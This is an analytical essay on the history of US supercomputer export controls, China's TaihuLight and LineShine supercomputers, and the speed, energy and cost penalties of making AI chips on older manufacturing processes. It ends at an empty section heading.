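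Counting processors looked like the simplest option. Officials could require a licence for any computer with, say, eight or more, and would not have to revise the rule whenever processors improved. But specialists couldn't agree on what counted as one processor, and the count indicated a computer's speed no better than MTOPS did. The rule would also have needed an exception for a few very fast processors.

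The Commerce Department's advisers also considered a measure of power dissipation, defined as watts per MTOPS relative to the size of the computer's case. They rejected it because two equally fast computers could score differently if one had a larger case or different disk drives. Because the measure was a ratio, it would not have limited the total electricity a computing centre could use.

Benchmarks would have based the limit on measured speed instead of theoretical speed, and the advisers suggested more study of Linpack, the test behind the TOP500. But an exporter could not know the result in advance, since it changed with the operating system the buyer installed. Industry representatives doubted that companies would ever agree on a test, and expected designers to find ways around whichever one the government chose. Another proposal was to control any computer fast enough for the TOP500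 list, or for its upper half, so that the limit would move automatically with the technology.

None of these measures dealt with clusters. Controls on interconnects, the switches and interface cards that turn separate computers into one system, would have done so directly. Officials and companies considered such controls extremely difficult, if not impossible, because factories around the world already made this equipment and sold it cheaply. Industry representatives thought controls were more feasible for some of the most advanced network equipment, which was proprietary and still depended on vendor support.

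A Defense Department official proposed instead using memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between processor and main memory. This would have singled out vector supercomputers from companies such as Cray, NEC and Fujitsu. The worldwide market for these machines was about 300 a year. The proposal would have restricted machines suited to work that clusters did badly, but not the clusters. The department was still reviewing the idea and gave no details. The Commerce Department later objected that formulas using memory or interconnect bandwidth required even more confidential data from manufacturers than MTOPS did.

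The GAO also considered the Stanford proposal to rate computers by the performance a buyer could reach later. A machine with four processor slots would count as having four processors even if it shipped with one. Critics replied that owners could still join several machines after delivery, or install faster chips that did not exist at the time of sale.

Livermore's analysis suggested a simpler option, raising the limit to the level that clusters had reached. This would at least make the rules consistent, but the government would have to keep revising them as clusters improved.

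In 2001 reports, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, joined the GAO in calling for an end to MTOPS. The Center argued that no technical measure would work and that the controls should be abolished. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, President Clinton also favoured ending the controls that January, but the law Congress had passed after the Russian sales prevented it. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law.

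### Adjusted Peak Performance

The replacement took effect in April 2006, after the United States and 39 other countries had agreed on it in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum for coordinating export controls. Adjusted Peak Performance counts only 64-bit arithmetic and gives more weight to vector processors:

APP = 0.9 × (vector peak) + 0.3 × (peak of all other processors)

The result is in weighted teraflops when both peaks are in teraflop/s. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the Commerce Department's renamed export office, explained that it dropped shorter numbers because ordinary processors had acquired fast multimedia circuits that inflated their MTOPS ratings by as much as a factor of two. The weights reflected how the two kinds of machine performed on a range of real programs, and the bureau called the 0.3 a rough approximation.

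The new limit for tier 3 was 0.75 weighted teraflops. A computer made entirely of vector processors reached it at a peak of about 0.83 teraflop/s (0.75/0.9), while one without vector processors reached it at 2.5 teraflop/s (0.75/0.3), three times as much.

ASCI Red had a peak of about 1.84 teraflop/s in 1997 and no vector processors. It would have scored 0.55, which is below the limit, so a manufacturer could have sold a copy to China without a licence. Japan's Earth Simulator would have scored about 37, nearly 50 times the limit. Virginia Tech's System X would have scored about 5.3 if a company had sold it as one machine, but each of its 1,100 Power Macs would have scored only about 0.005.

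The rule had narrowed to machines that commodity clusters could not easily match. A government review in 2004 had identified what the bureau called "a controllable class of high-end proprietary computer systems", meaning vector machines and clusters with special hardware. Officials chose a limit of 0.75 partly because China already had commodity clusters on the TOP500 list, and they openly dropped controls on slower, more widely available systems. Vector machines, though, had already become rare. Governments have since raised the limit several times.

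### Whether the delay was worth having

Controls that eventually fail may still delay the countries they target. The most disputed example is Cray's 1990 application to sell a supercomputer to India. The deal collapsed in 1993, after India had built its own supercomputer, which it then marketed in competition with Cray. Johnston reports that a US Chamber of Commerce representative called this "a horror story". Supporters of controls said the licensing process had set back India's covert nuclear work by four years. They also argued that Cray had not lost the sale to a foreign rival, since India had to build its own machine because no foreign company was offering an equivalent.

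The second part of that argument is stronger. A 1998 Department of Energy study, which the GAO summarises, suggests that India's weapons work had only a modest need for a supercomputer, so the delay may not have slowed it much. A new nuclear state could design simple weapons on personal computers. The study also concluded that India and Pakistan could make better use of computers between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS after their nuclear tests of May 1998, because simulations have to be checked against test data. A supercomputer would therefore probably have helped India less in 1990 than in 1998.

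The case for delay is stronger for China, which had agreed to stop nuclear testing and would have to rely more on simulation. According to the House Select Committee, a full three-dimensional model of a nuclear explosion required at least a million MTOPS, about 14 times the performance of the best known cluster in 2000. Export limits could still have mattered at that level, even though they were failing at 28,000 MTOPS. Reinsch, who opposed tight limits, conceded that Cold War controls had helped keep large machines that needed extensive support away from the Soviet bloc. Those controls had failed for computers that sold by the thousands.

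Delay could also reduce export earnings. Reinsch argued that the Pentagon depended on a strong computer industry but bought less than 10% of its output, so export earnings were paying for research that benefited the military. His argument is persuasive for exports in general but less so for exports to the countries under the limits. McLoughlin and Fergusson calculated that China took about 3% of US exports of computers and components in 2004.

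### Availability then and now

US law described foreign availability as a reason to lift a control, meaning that buyers could get goods of comparable quality from other countries, without restriction and in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. The limits of the 1990s should have held under this test. In 1998 the GAO found that American companies dominated the world market and that Japan and Germany, the main other suppliers, had similar controls. China, India and Russia built only a few machines of their own, and these were slower.

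Reinsch considered the test out of date for computers because American products were themselves available everywhere and many countries did not restrict their resale. His staff had searched the internet and found dealers in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering computers above 2,000 MTOPS. He said the United States could not control such machines unless it restricted sales even to its closest allies. He also held up a new IBM processor, smaller than a fingernail and rated at more than 2,000 MTOPS, and told the senators that the discussion "should not be about the box; it should be about the chips".

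Like those computers, AI chips are small, many companies own them, and older ones are sold second-hand. Gaming processors, which anyone can buy, can do some of the same work. The dominance of American designers does not guarantee control, since American companies were also dominant in 1998.

Reinsch pointed out that a weapons programme might need only four or five computers, or perhaps ten, so even a small leak could defeat the limit. A frontier AI developer, however, needs tens of thousands of chips or more. Second-hand dealers and careless resellers could supply a weapons laboratory in the 1990s far more easily than they could fill a data centre of that size. The legal test of "sufficient quantity", which Reinsch thought irrelevant to weapons, is therefore much more relevant to AI.

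Production of advanced AI chips is also more concentrated than production of supercomputer parts was in the 1990s. Supercomputers then often used the same processors as office machines, and factories in many countries made the equipment to network them. The best AI chips go mainly into data centres, and only a few companies can make them or their memory. China could build its clusters in 2000 without making a competitive processor because it could buy American ones. A country cut off from the best AI chips has to use older ones or manufacture its own.

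## Sunway TaihuLight and the 2015 ban on US processors

In 2015, the United States stopped four Chinese institutions from freely buying American processors for their supercomputers. In June 2016, Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer with Chinese processors, took first place on the TOP500. The centre that runs TaihuLight was not one of the four, so this is not a simple case of cause and effect.

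### The ban

The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), in force from 18 February, added the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. NUDT had used American processors to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and officials believed that both served "nuclear explosive activities". Some accounts date the ban to April, when the press reported it. According to Intel's statement in The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015), the department had already told the company in August 2014 that it needed a licence to supply certain Chinese supercomputer projects, and had then refused it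 one.

Unlike the earlier MTOPS limits, which depended on a computer's speed, this rule applied to specific buyers. The four institutions needed a licence for any item covered by US export regulations, so ordering more of the slower American processors would not have helped them. But the rule did not cover other Chinese centres, including the one in Wuxi that was about to receive TaihuLight.

The ban most affected Tianhe-2, a machine in Guangzhou that had led the TOP500 since June 2013 using Intel's Xeon processors and Xeon Phi accelerators. NUDT intended to replace the accelerators with Intel's next model, Knights Landing. According to The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips*, the upgrade was due by the end of 2015 and would have raised the machine's peak to about 100 petaflop/s.

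### How TaihuLight reached first place

*The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016) is the builders' account of the machine. The table compares it with Tianhe-2 and Titan, then the fastest American supercomputer. All speeds are for 64-bit arithmetic.

| Machine | Processors | Network | Peak speed | Linpack speed | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway TaihuLight | 40,960 SW26010 (260 cores each) | Custom Chinese design | 125 petaflop/s | 93.0 petaflop/s | 74% |
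| Tianhe-2 | 32,000 Intel Xeon (12 cores) and 48,000 Xeon Phi (57 cores) | Custom Chinese design | 55 petaflop/s | 33.9 petaflop/s | 62% |
| Titan | AMD Opteron (16 cores) and Nvidia K20X, in equal numbers | Cray Gemini | 27 petaflop/s | 17.6 petaflop/s | 65% |

TaihuLight outperformed Tianhe-2 with about half as many processors. Each of its SW26010 chips had a peak of about three teraflop/s, on a par with Knights Landing, so its lead did not come from using many weak chips.

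The chip contains four groups of cores. In each group, one full-featured core handles management and communication, while 64 much simpler cores do nearly all the arithmetic. The simple cores cannot handle interrupts, the signals that make a processor drop one job for another. Instead of an ordinary data cache, each has a small local memory that the programmer must fill and empty. Conventional cores use much of their energy on circuits that keep a single stream of instructions moving quickly, and leaving these out frees power for arithmetic. The clock speed of 1.45 gigahertz also saves energy, because a slower chip can run at a lower voltage, and the energy for each operation is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage.

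TaihuLight drew 15.4 megawatts while running Linpack, and Tianhe-2 drew 17.8. TaihuLight achieved 6.05 gigaflop/s per watt, compared with 1.9 for Tianhe-2.

Courtland (2016), in *China Inches Toward the Exascale*, explains that moving data takes much of a supercomputer's power and that TaihuLight's design reduces this. TaihuLight had nine times the Linpack speed of Japan's K computer but slightly less memory. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, warns that it would have drawn significantly more power with a more reasonable amount of memory. Some of its advantage in performance per watt therefore came from having less memory than many programs need.

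The network was Chinese as well, although the same designers had used InfiniBand in their previous machine. The new network joined processors in fully connected groups of 256, then linked the groups through central switches. Each processor could exchange 16 gigabytes per second with the rest of the machine, with a delay of about one microsecond. Feldman judged this performance roughly equal to that of the InfiniBand then on sale.

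TaihuLight is good evidence that China could design a fast processor without American help. But the builders did not disclose the process node of its SW26010 processor, so we can't use it to tell how much slower or less energy-efficient an older manufacturing process makes a chip. TaihuLight did use an older type of memory, DDR3, when DDR4 was already available.

### Slow memory and HPCG

An SW26010 can perform about 3,060 billion operations per second but fetch only 136.5 billion bytes per second from memory. A program must therefore do 22.4 operations on every byte it fetches to keep the cores fully busy. Knights Landing needed only 7.2. Lockwood (2016), in *An uninformed perspective on TaihuLight's design*, puts the figure for Titan's Nvidia chips at 5.3 and points out that a program balanced for them would use only about a quarter of an SW26010's speed. A quarter of TaihuLight's peak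 is about 30 petaflop/s, slightly more than Titan's peak of 27.

Results on HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradients) suggest that this estimate was about right. HPCG, like Linpack, solves a large set of equations, but each equation contains at most 27 unknowns, which stand for neighbouring points on a three-dimensional grid. For each coefficient it fetches, the computer does one multiplication and one addition. A 64-bit coefficient takes eight bytes, and its position typically takes another four. In the time an SW26010 takes to fetch those 12 bytes, it could do about 270 operations instead of two. By this rough calculation, memory bandwidth alone would limit TaihuLight to about 0.7% of its peak.

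*HPCG Update* (Dongarra, Heroux and Luszczek, 2016) lists Sunway TaihuLight at 0.371 petaflop/s on the HPCG benchmark, or 0.3% of its peak. That was 15% above Titan's 0.322, although TaihuLight was more than five times as fast as Titan on Linpack. Tianhe-2 scored 0.580, and the much smaller K computer scored 0.554, or 4.9% of its peak.

Dongarra and his co-authors describe HPCG and Linpack as the two ends of a spectrum on which real programs fall. The Next Platform also cautioned against dismissing TaihuLight as a stunt because of its HPCG score, since all the leading machines reached only a few percent of their peak performance on that test. AI training resembles Linpack more than HPCG, so a machine with TaihuLight's imbalance would lose less performance in training than in climate modelling. It would still lose some, because some steps in a neural network do little arithmetic for each number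 they fetch from memory.

### What it took to program

Three programs written for TaihuLight were finalists for the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. Two of them ran at 30 to 40 petaflop/s because researchers had rebuilt them to suit the chip.

To model ocean waves, the programmers divided the sea into blocks and separated each block's edge from its interior. The simple cores worked on the interior while the management core exchanged edge data with neighbouring blocks. The model reached 30.7 petaflop/s on 8.5 million cores. Another team devised a new algorithm to simulate how microscopic structures in materials coarsen over time, and reached 39.7 petaflop/s.

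The Community Atmosphere Model, a widely used climate program, was harder to adapt. Researchers had built up its code over decades, and climate scientists wanted to keep a single version for all machines. Fu and his colleagues first ran it on the management cores alone, which supply about 3% of the chip's arithmetic. They then rewrote part of it by hand and used automatic tools to convert the rest for the simple cores, which supply the other 97%. Some of the most arithmetic-heavy sections ran up to 22 times as fast, but the whole model ran only about twice as fast as it had on the management cores alone.

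Adding cabinets had limits too. A different atmospheric program, working on a problem of fixed size, took 4.74 hours on one cabinet of 1,024 processors and 0.41 hours on 16 cabinets. Doubling to 32 cabinets slowed it to 0.49 hours, because communication now took up the largest share of the running time.

Developers also have to rewrite much of the code for the simple cores whenever the original software is upgraded, according to *O2ATH* (2023), which describes a tool for moving programs onto Sunway machines. A government can pay for this when it cares about a few programs, as the Soviet Union did with its parallel machines, but the burden is heavier for a centre with hundreds of users, each with their own software.

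### Did the ban produce the chip?

Many observers expected the ban to backfire. Horst Simon, deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, predicted that it would give China more reason to develop its own technology (China Daily, 2015). After TaihuLight appeared, Lockwood thought it very likely that the ban had sped up China's effort.

The dates do not fit this explanation for TaihuLight itself. Its designers had already used an earlier 16-core processor from the same family in Sunway BlueLight, which was deployed in 2011. Fu and his colleagues were developing software on a pilot system by about the middle of 2015, only a few months after the ban, which is too little time to design and manufacture a new processor. Feldman also concluded that the ban probably did not affect the machine's timetable.

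The ban mattered a good deal for Tianhe-2. In July 2015 Yutong Lu, who oversaw the design of the Tianhe machines, announced that a Chinese accelerator, the Matrix-2000, would replace the Intel parts. WikiChip reports that NUDT was already planning this chip before the ban. But NUDT had originally planned to use Intel's Knights Landing, according to *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (Feldman, 2017).

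The substitute, the Matrix-2000 accelerator, was good but late. HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017) reports that each chip peaks at 2.46 teraflop/s and draws about 240 watts. Jack Dongarra of the TOP500 put it at about the level of Knights Landing and called this impressive after roughly two years of work. NUDT said a Chinese factory had made the chip but did not want the process disclosed. The upgrade was only a quarter complete in September 2017, almost two years after the original target, and the machine still relied on Intel Xeons as its main processors. Like TaihuLight, it also had low memory bandwidth relative to its computing power. insideHPC's *China Upgrading Milky Way 2 Supercomputer to 95 Petaflops* (2017) reports 23 operations for every byte fetched from memory.

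China's processor programme was already running on at least two tracks before the ban, so the ban did not create it. The ban did turn the Matrix-2000 from a possible alternative into a necessity, and one machine used more than 35,000 of the chips. It delayed NUDT by about two years but did not hold back China as a whole, because within 16 months another centre had a computer almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2.

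### The successors

In June 2019 the US government expanded the list to include the computer maker Sugon, three related companies and a computing institute in Wuxi, according to Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List*. In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security added seven more organisations, including the national centre in Shenzhen, and this time told its officials to refuse licences by default.

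Meanwhile, China stopped publishing Linpack results for its fastest machines, so much of what outsiders know comes from scientific papers. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) describes a simulation on TaihuLight's successor that used 107,520 processors with 390 cores each, or almost 42 million cores. Each processor could fetch 307 gigabytes per second from memory, a little over twice as much as an SW26010, but the paper still calls the memory modest. *Towards Exascale Computation for Turbomachinery Flows* (2023) found that memory could also limit a simulation of airflow. Even less is public about Tianhe Xingyi, a successor to Tianhe-2. Tom's Hardware's *China uses mysterious homegrown chips for new Tianhe Xingyi supercomputer* identifies its chips as the MT3000 but gives no confirmed specifications.

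LineShine's TOP500 entry in June 2026 partly lifted the secrecy. The machine is at the Shenzhen centre, and its chief designer is Yutong Lu. Hardware development began in 2023, two years after the centre's listing. Its 45,360 LX2 processors reached 2.198 exaflop/s on Linpack, and it kept first place in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

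*Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) shows how much LineShine's designers have reduced the memory problem. Each LX2 has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory with a bandwidth of about four terabytes per second, nearly 30 times that of an SW26010. LineShine now leads the HPCG ranking as well, with 22.0 petaflop/s, about a quarter more than El Capitan.

LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts and delivers 52.1 gigaflop/s per watt, about 15% less than El Capitan's 60.9. At TaihuLight's efficiency, reaching the same Linpack speed would have taken more than 360 megawatts. So most of China's progress over the decade came from better processors, and only a small part came from using more electricity.

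Nobody has confirmed who makes the LX2 or on what process. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the Top500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* names a 7-nanometre-class process at SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, as the obvious candidate, because US controls rule out the alternatives. The same article reports that Jon Peddie Research, a market-research firm, attributes the design to Huawei. If the guess about SMIC is right, LineShine lost surprisingly little efficiency in 64-bit arithmetic by using an older process.

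The comparison is much less favourable for AI. An LX2 has a peak of 241 teraflop/s with 16-bit numbers, about a quarter of an H100's speed, and draws nearly as much power. By that measure, LineShine, the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500, is equivalent to about 11,000 H100s. Those would draw roughly 14 megawatts at the servers, a third of what LineShine uses. LineShine's designers gave priority to the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need, so it is a poor guide to what a Chinese chip designed for AI could do.

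## What an older manufacturing process costs in speed, energy and money

Two studies give very different estimates of how much a developer loses by doing AI work on chips from an older process. Khan and Mann (2020) wrote in *AI Chips* that the same work can cost tens to thousands of times more on older or general-purpose chips than on the best AI chips. *Defying Moore*, a 2025 article in the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that moving from a 12-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one speeds up typical AI programs by 2.9 times at most. A rival might well make up a 2.9-fold difference by building more chips, but could hardly make up one as large as Khan and Mann describe.

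### The CSET cost model

Khan and Mann wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University. Their model adds the cost of producing a chip to the cost of the electricity it uses.

The model bases its production costs on Nvidia's P100, a 16-nanometre chip from 2016 with 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres. On a 5-nanometre process, the same area holds 90.7 billion transistors, and one silicon wafer yields 71.4 such chips, according to 雷锋网's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020). For each older process, the model calculates the cost of enough silicon to hold the same 90.7 billion transistors. The prices below come from *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, and dividing the wafer price by the chip price gives the number of chips per wafer.

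| Process | Mass production | Price per wafer | Chips per wafer | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | 2015 | $3,984 | 12.0 | $331 |
| 10 nm | 2017 | $5,992 | 21.9 | $274 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $9,346 | 40.1 | $233 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,988 | 71.4 | $238 |

The 16-nanometre version would cover about 3,600 square millimetres, more than four times the maximum area of a chip. In practice, a builder would need several linked chips. Design adds $108 to the cost of the 5-nanometre chip, and packaging and testing add $80, bringing the total to $426.

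Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, judged CSET's wafer prices too high at 5 nanometres and too low at 90. CSET applied TSMC's average ratio of costs to profit to every process, although margins are higher on old ones. It also wrote off about 25% of a factory's remaining value each year, whereas TSMC writes off equipment in equal parts over five years. Jones sells a competing price model, but correcting the prices would make the newest process look better compared with old ones. Rumoured prices in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* are close to CSET's, at $10,000 for 7 nanometres and $16,000 for 5.

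Most of the tenfold difference in cost in CSET's table comes from electricity. Khan and Mann write that the energy costs of older chips "quickly balloon to unaffordable levels". Fabrication costs differ much less, and the 16-nanometre version in the table costs only 39% more to make than the 5-nanometre one. *Defying Moore* estimates that a transistor costs about half as much at 5 nanometres as at 12, while Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* cites a Google finding that the cost per transistor has been flat since 28 nanometres.

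The importance of electricity costs depends on the price of the chip. An H100 running at its rated 700 watts for three years uses about 18,400 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $1,840 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. That is more than four times the $426 production cost given by CSET, but only 7% of the H100's 2025 price of $26,000 given by Epoch AI. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that energy averaged 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy, while AI chips took 44%, the rest of the servers 29% and the cluster's network 17%. If a developer's electricity use tripled and nothing else changed, this total would rise by only 18%. The total excludes the data centre itself, which also costs more as power use rises.

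CSET's accounting applies better to a state that makes its own chips than to a customer of Nvidia. Such a state does not pay Nvidia's profit margin, so electricity is a larger share of its costs.

### Age and specialisation

CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter*, a short companion to the main report, separates the two disadvantages that the phrase "tens to thousands" covers. Over a three-year life, a chip made with a state-of-the-art process is at least ten times as cost-effective as a similar chip made with an old one. For training, a chip designed for AI is a further 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as a general-purpose processor. Multiplying the two gives a combined range of 100 to 10,000 times.

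A country that designs its own AI chips, as China does, avoids the second handicap and could face only the tenfold penalty for age. The brief counts every process of 16 nanometres or smaller as state of the art, so that penalty applies to chips made on older processes, not to new AI chips made at 12 or 7 nanometres.

Some later writers have missed this distinction. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) cites Khan and Mann's finding that state-of-the-art AI chips are 33 times as cost-effective as AI chips from "trailing" processes, and concludes that a large model built on trailing chips would cost at least 33 times as much. Khan and Mann's CSET model goes back to 90 nanometres, so the 33 probably describes a process far older than anyone would now choose for AI.

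Khan and Mann's own figures suggest a smaller efficiency gap between recent processes. According to 雷锋网, they found that processor efficiency had doubled every 2.6 years since 2000. At that rate, efficiency would rise about 3.8-fold over the five years between the 16-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes, including gains from better design.

### How the 12-nanometre study reaches 2.9

*Defying Moore* starts from the observation that a faster chip speeds up only part of an AI program. It sorts a program's operations into three kinds. Compute-heavy operations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers, keep the arithmetic units busy. Bandwidth-heavy operations spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. Latency-heavy operations are too small or irregular to make full use of either. The overall gain from a newer process is then an extension of Amdahl's law:

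speed-up = 1 / (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

Each *r* is the share of running time that one kind of operation takes on the older chip, so the three shares add up to one. Each *s* is how many times faster the newer chip performs that kind of operation. The subscripts stand for bandwidth, compute and latency.

For a move from 12 to 3 nanometres on a chip of the same size, the researchers set the arithmetic speedup (s_c) at 14.5, because 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits fit and each runs 2.165 times as fast. They assume both chips have the same memory, so they set the memory bandwidth speedup (s_bw) at 1. Extra circuits help less with latency-heavy operations, so for that speedup (s_l) they raise 6.7 to a power between 0.25 and 1. A power of 0.5 gives about 2.6.

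The article treats a large language model as a program that spends 64% of its time on compute-heavy operations, 26% on bandwidth-heavy ones and 10% on latency-heavy ones. The sum in brackets is 0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6, or 0.26 + 0.044 + 0.039 = 0.343, and the speed-up is 1/0.343, or 2.9. Waiting for memory takes up three-quarters of the remaining time, so even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise the speed-up only to about 3.3.

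The table gives the article's estimates for each process relative to 12 nanometres. Delay is the time a circuit takes to switch.

| Process | Area per transistor | Power | Delay | Speed on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 7 nm | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 2.0 |
| 5 nm | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 2.6 |
| 3 nm | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 2.9 |

Dividing 2.9 by 2.0 gives the gain from 7 to 3 nanometres, 1.45 times.

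To check the formula, the researchers used it to predict how fast Nvidia's A100 would be compared with its predecessor, the V100, and then timed both chips on six AI programs. For BERT, a language model, they predicted that the A100 would be 2.3 times as fast and measured 2.1. The prediction was exactly right for a medical imaging program and somewhat too high for four of the others. The largest error was for a recommendation system, where they predicted 1.8 and measured 1.2. These errors suggest that, if anything, the formula overstates the benefit of a better chip.

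### Testing the assumptions

The 64% share for compute-heavy operations is questionable because, according to the article, it comes from a hypothetical 3-nanometre successor to the H100. The formula requires shares from the older chip, since a newer chip shortens the arithmetic and so changes the shares. If compute-heavy operations take 64% of the time on the newer chip, the 12-nanometre chip would need about 9.8 times as long for the whole program, using the same values of *s*.

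The shares measured on the V100 are safer to use. For BERT they are 72% compute, 25% bandwidth and 3% latency, which gives a speed-up of 3.2. A speech recognition program that spends 80% of its time on compute-heavy operations would run 4.5 times as fast, so 2.9 is not the maximum speed-up for all AI work. However, an s_c of 14.5 is a favorable assumption for the newer chip. Even at the old clock speed, 6.7 times as many transistors would draw 2.9 times as much power, according to the table's power figures, and cooling might not allow that.

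The assumption that older and newer chips have equal memory matters more. According to the article, circuits for connecting to high-bandwidth memory exist even at 16 nanometres, so a 12-nanometre processor could use the same memory as a 3-nanometre one if its maker could buy it. In practice, newer chips usually come with faster memory. The A100 performed bandwidth-heavy operations 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as the V100. The validation used the two chips' real bandwidths, so it tested the formula but not the assumption of equal memory.

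*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the size and bandwidth of memory on Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At that rate, bandwidth would grow about 2.8 times in five years. Setting s_bw to 2.8 instead of 1 raises the gain of a 3-nanometre process over a 12-nanometre one from 2.9 to 5.7, so memory five years behind would roughly double the gap. US export controls also cover high-bandwidth memory.

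The effect also depends on what the chips are doing. When a language model writes text for one user, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory for each token (a word or part of a word) and performs only about two operations with each parameter. In that case, a chip made with an older process is almost as fast as a newer one if their memory is equal. Training processes many pieces of text together and reuses each parameter many times, so arithmetic takes up a larger share of the time and the manufacturing process has more effect on speed. The article uses BERT, a small model by current standards, to represent all large language models, and states that changing workloads could alter its findings.

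It also considers one machine at a time because it treats methods for distributed training as a separate matter. It cites research in which perfect data exchange between chips improved performance by 10 to 40%. The figure of 2.9 therefore leaves out the extra time a larger cluster of slower chips would lose to communication.

### The Galileo design

The article then argues that a better-designed 12-nanometre chip could beat Nvidia chips made with newer processes. Its proposed chip, Galileo, consists of many identical units, each with a simple control core, arithmetic circuits and some memory. A small programmable core in each unit sends data directly to the other units that need it. Galileo leaves out the 64-bit arithmetic and some other circuits that Nvidia's chips have.

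The researchers simulated two versions. The smaller one has about the same peak speed as the 7-nanometre A100 but does 2.2 times as much training work, because its arithmetic units spend less time idle. It also does about six times as much training work per watt. The larger one trains 1.1 times as fast as the 5-nanometre H100 on average across the test programs, with three times the performance per watt.

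The larger version is slower than the H100 at training BERT, the test closest to today's main use of AI chips. The researchers attribute this to the H100's ability to switch to 8-bit numbers, which Galileo could also adopt. They used the 350-watt H100, which peaks at 756 trillion 16-bit operations per second, rather than the 700-watt version, which reaches 989 trillion. Galileo reaches 590 trillion. It also has less memory, 32 gigabytes to the H100's 80. A trillion 8-bit parameters would fill 32 Galileo chips or 13 H100s, and training requires storing other data too.

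Nobody has built Galileo, and the article calls software a significant hurdle for any new design. Competitors could also use the same ideas in a 3-nanometre chip, which would restore the newer process's advantage. Galileo is better evidence that Nvidia's chips can be improved than that a 12-nanometre process is good enough.

There is other evidence that design matters more than the process. According to the National Academies, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, attributes the large gains in AI chips' energy efficiency over the past decade to shortening number formats from 32 bits to four, not to smaller transistors. A designer using an older process can adopt short formats too. But going below four bits would add little, so future improvements will have to come from elsewhere.

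### Voltage and energy per operation

Chips made with an older process are slower and also use more power. By the article's estimates, a circuit at 12 nanometres draws about 2.3 times (1/0.43) as much power as the same circuit at 5 or 3 nanometres.

Each time a circuit switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, *C*, which takes energy proportional to *CV*², where *V* is the voltage. CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* explains that for decades, smaller transistors could also run at lower voltages, a pattern called Dennard scaling. If length, capacitance and voltage all shrink to 0.7 of their old values, the energy falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or 34% of what it was. If the voltage stays the same, the energy falls only to 70%. Once voltages stopped falling in step with size, each new process saved much less energy.

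An operator with plenty of chips can save energy by running them slowly at a lower voltage, as in TaihuLight. But transistors leak current even when they are not switching, so they leak for longer during a slower operation. The table shows a hypothetical chip that initially spends 80 units of energy per operation on switching and 20 on leakage. Its leakage power is assumed to fall in proportion to voltage.

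| Voltage | Speed of each chip | Chips needed for the same work | Switching energy | Leakage energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 80% | 70% | 1.4 | 51 | 23 | 74 |
| 60% | 35% | 2.9 | 29 | 34 | 63 |
| 50% | 15% | 6.7 | 20 | 67 | 87 |

The first step saves 26% of the energy but requires about 40% more chips. The second then doubles the number of chips and saves much less energy, and the third wastes both energy and chips. In this example, slowing the chips never brings the total below 63, while moving to a 5-nanometre process would bring it to about 43 without loss of speed. Owners of newer chips can lower their voltage too. A country short of AI chips but not of electricity would do better to run each chip as fast as cooling allows.

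Lowering the processor's voltage does little to reduce the energy spent on memory. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit arithmetic operation and about five picojoules for reading one bit from main memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as the arithmetic. A chip that uses each number many times before fetching another can save more energy than one with smaller transistors, which helps explain Galileo's simulated efficiency.

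Newer processes have also cut the energy needed for arithmetic more than the energy needed to move data. *Exstill* (2026) compares measurements at 45 nanometres with later ones. The energy needed for arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, but the energy needed to send a signal along a wire fell by less than a factor of two, and the energy needed to reach external memory over a conventional connection did not fall. Memory access took less energy once manufacturers placed high-bandwidth memory close to the processor, which is a change in packaging. A country with good packaging and memory would therefore lose fairly little energy efficiency by using an older process for work that mostly moves data.

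### Performance per dollar and the gap between the studies

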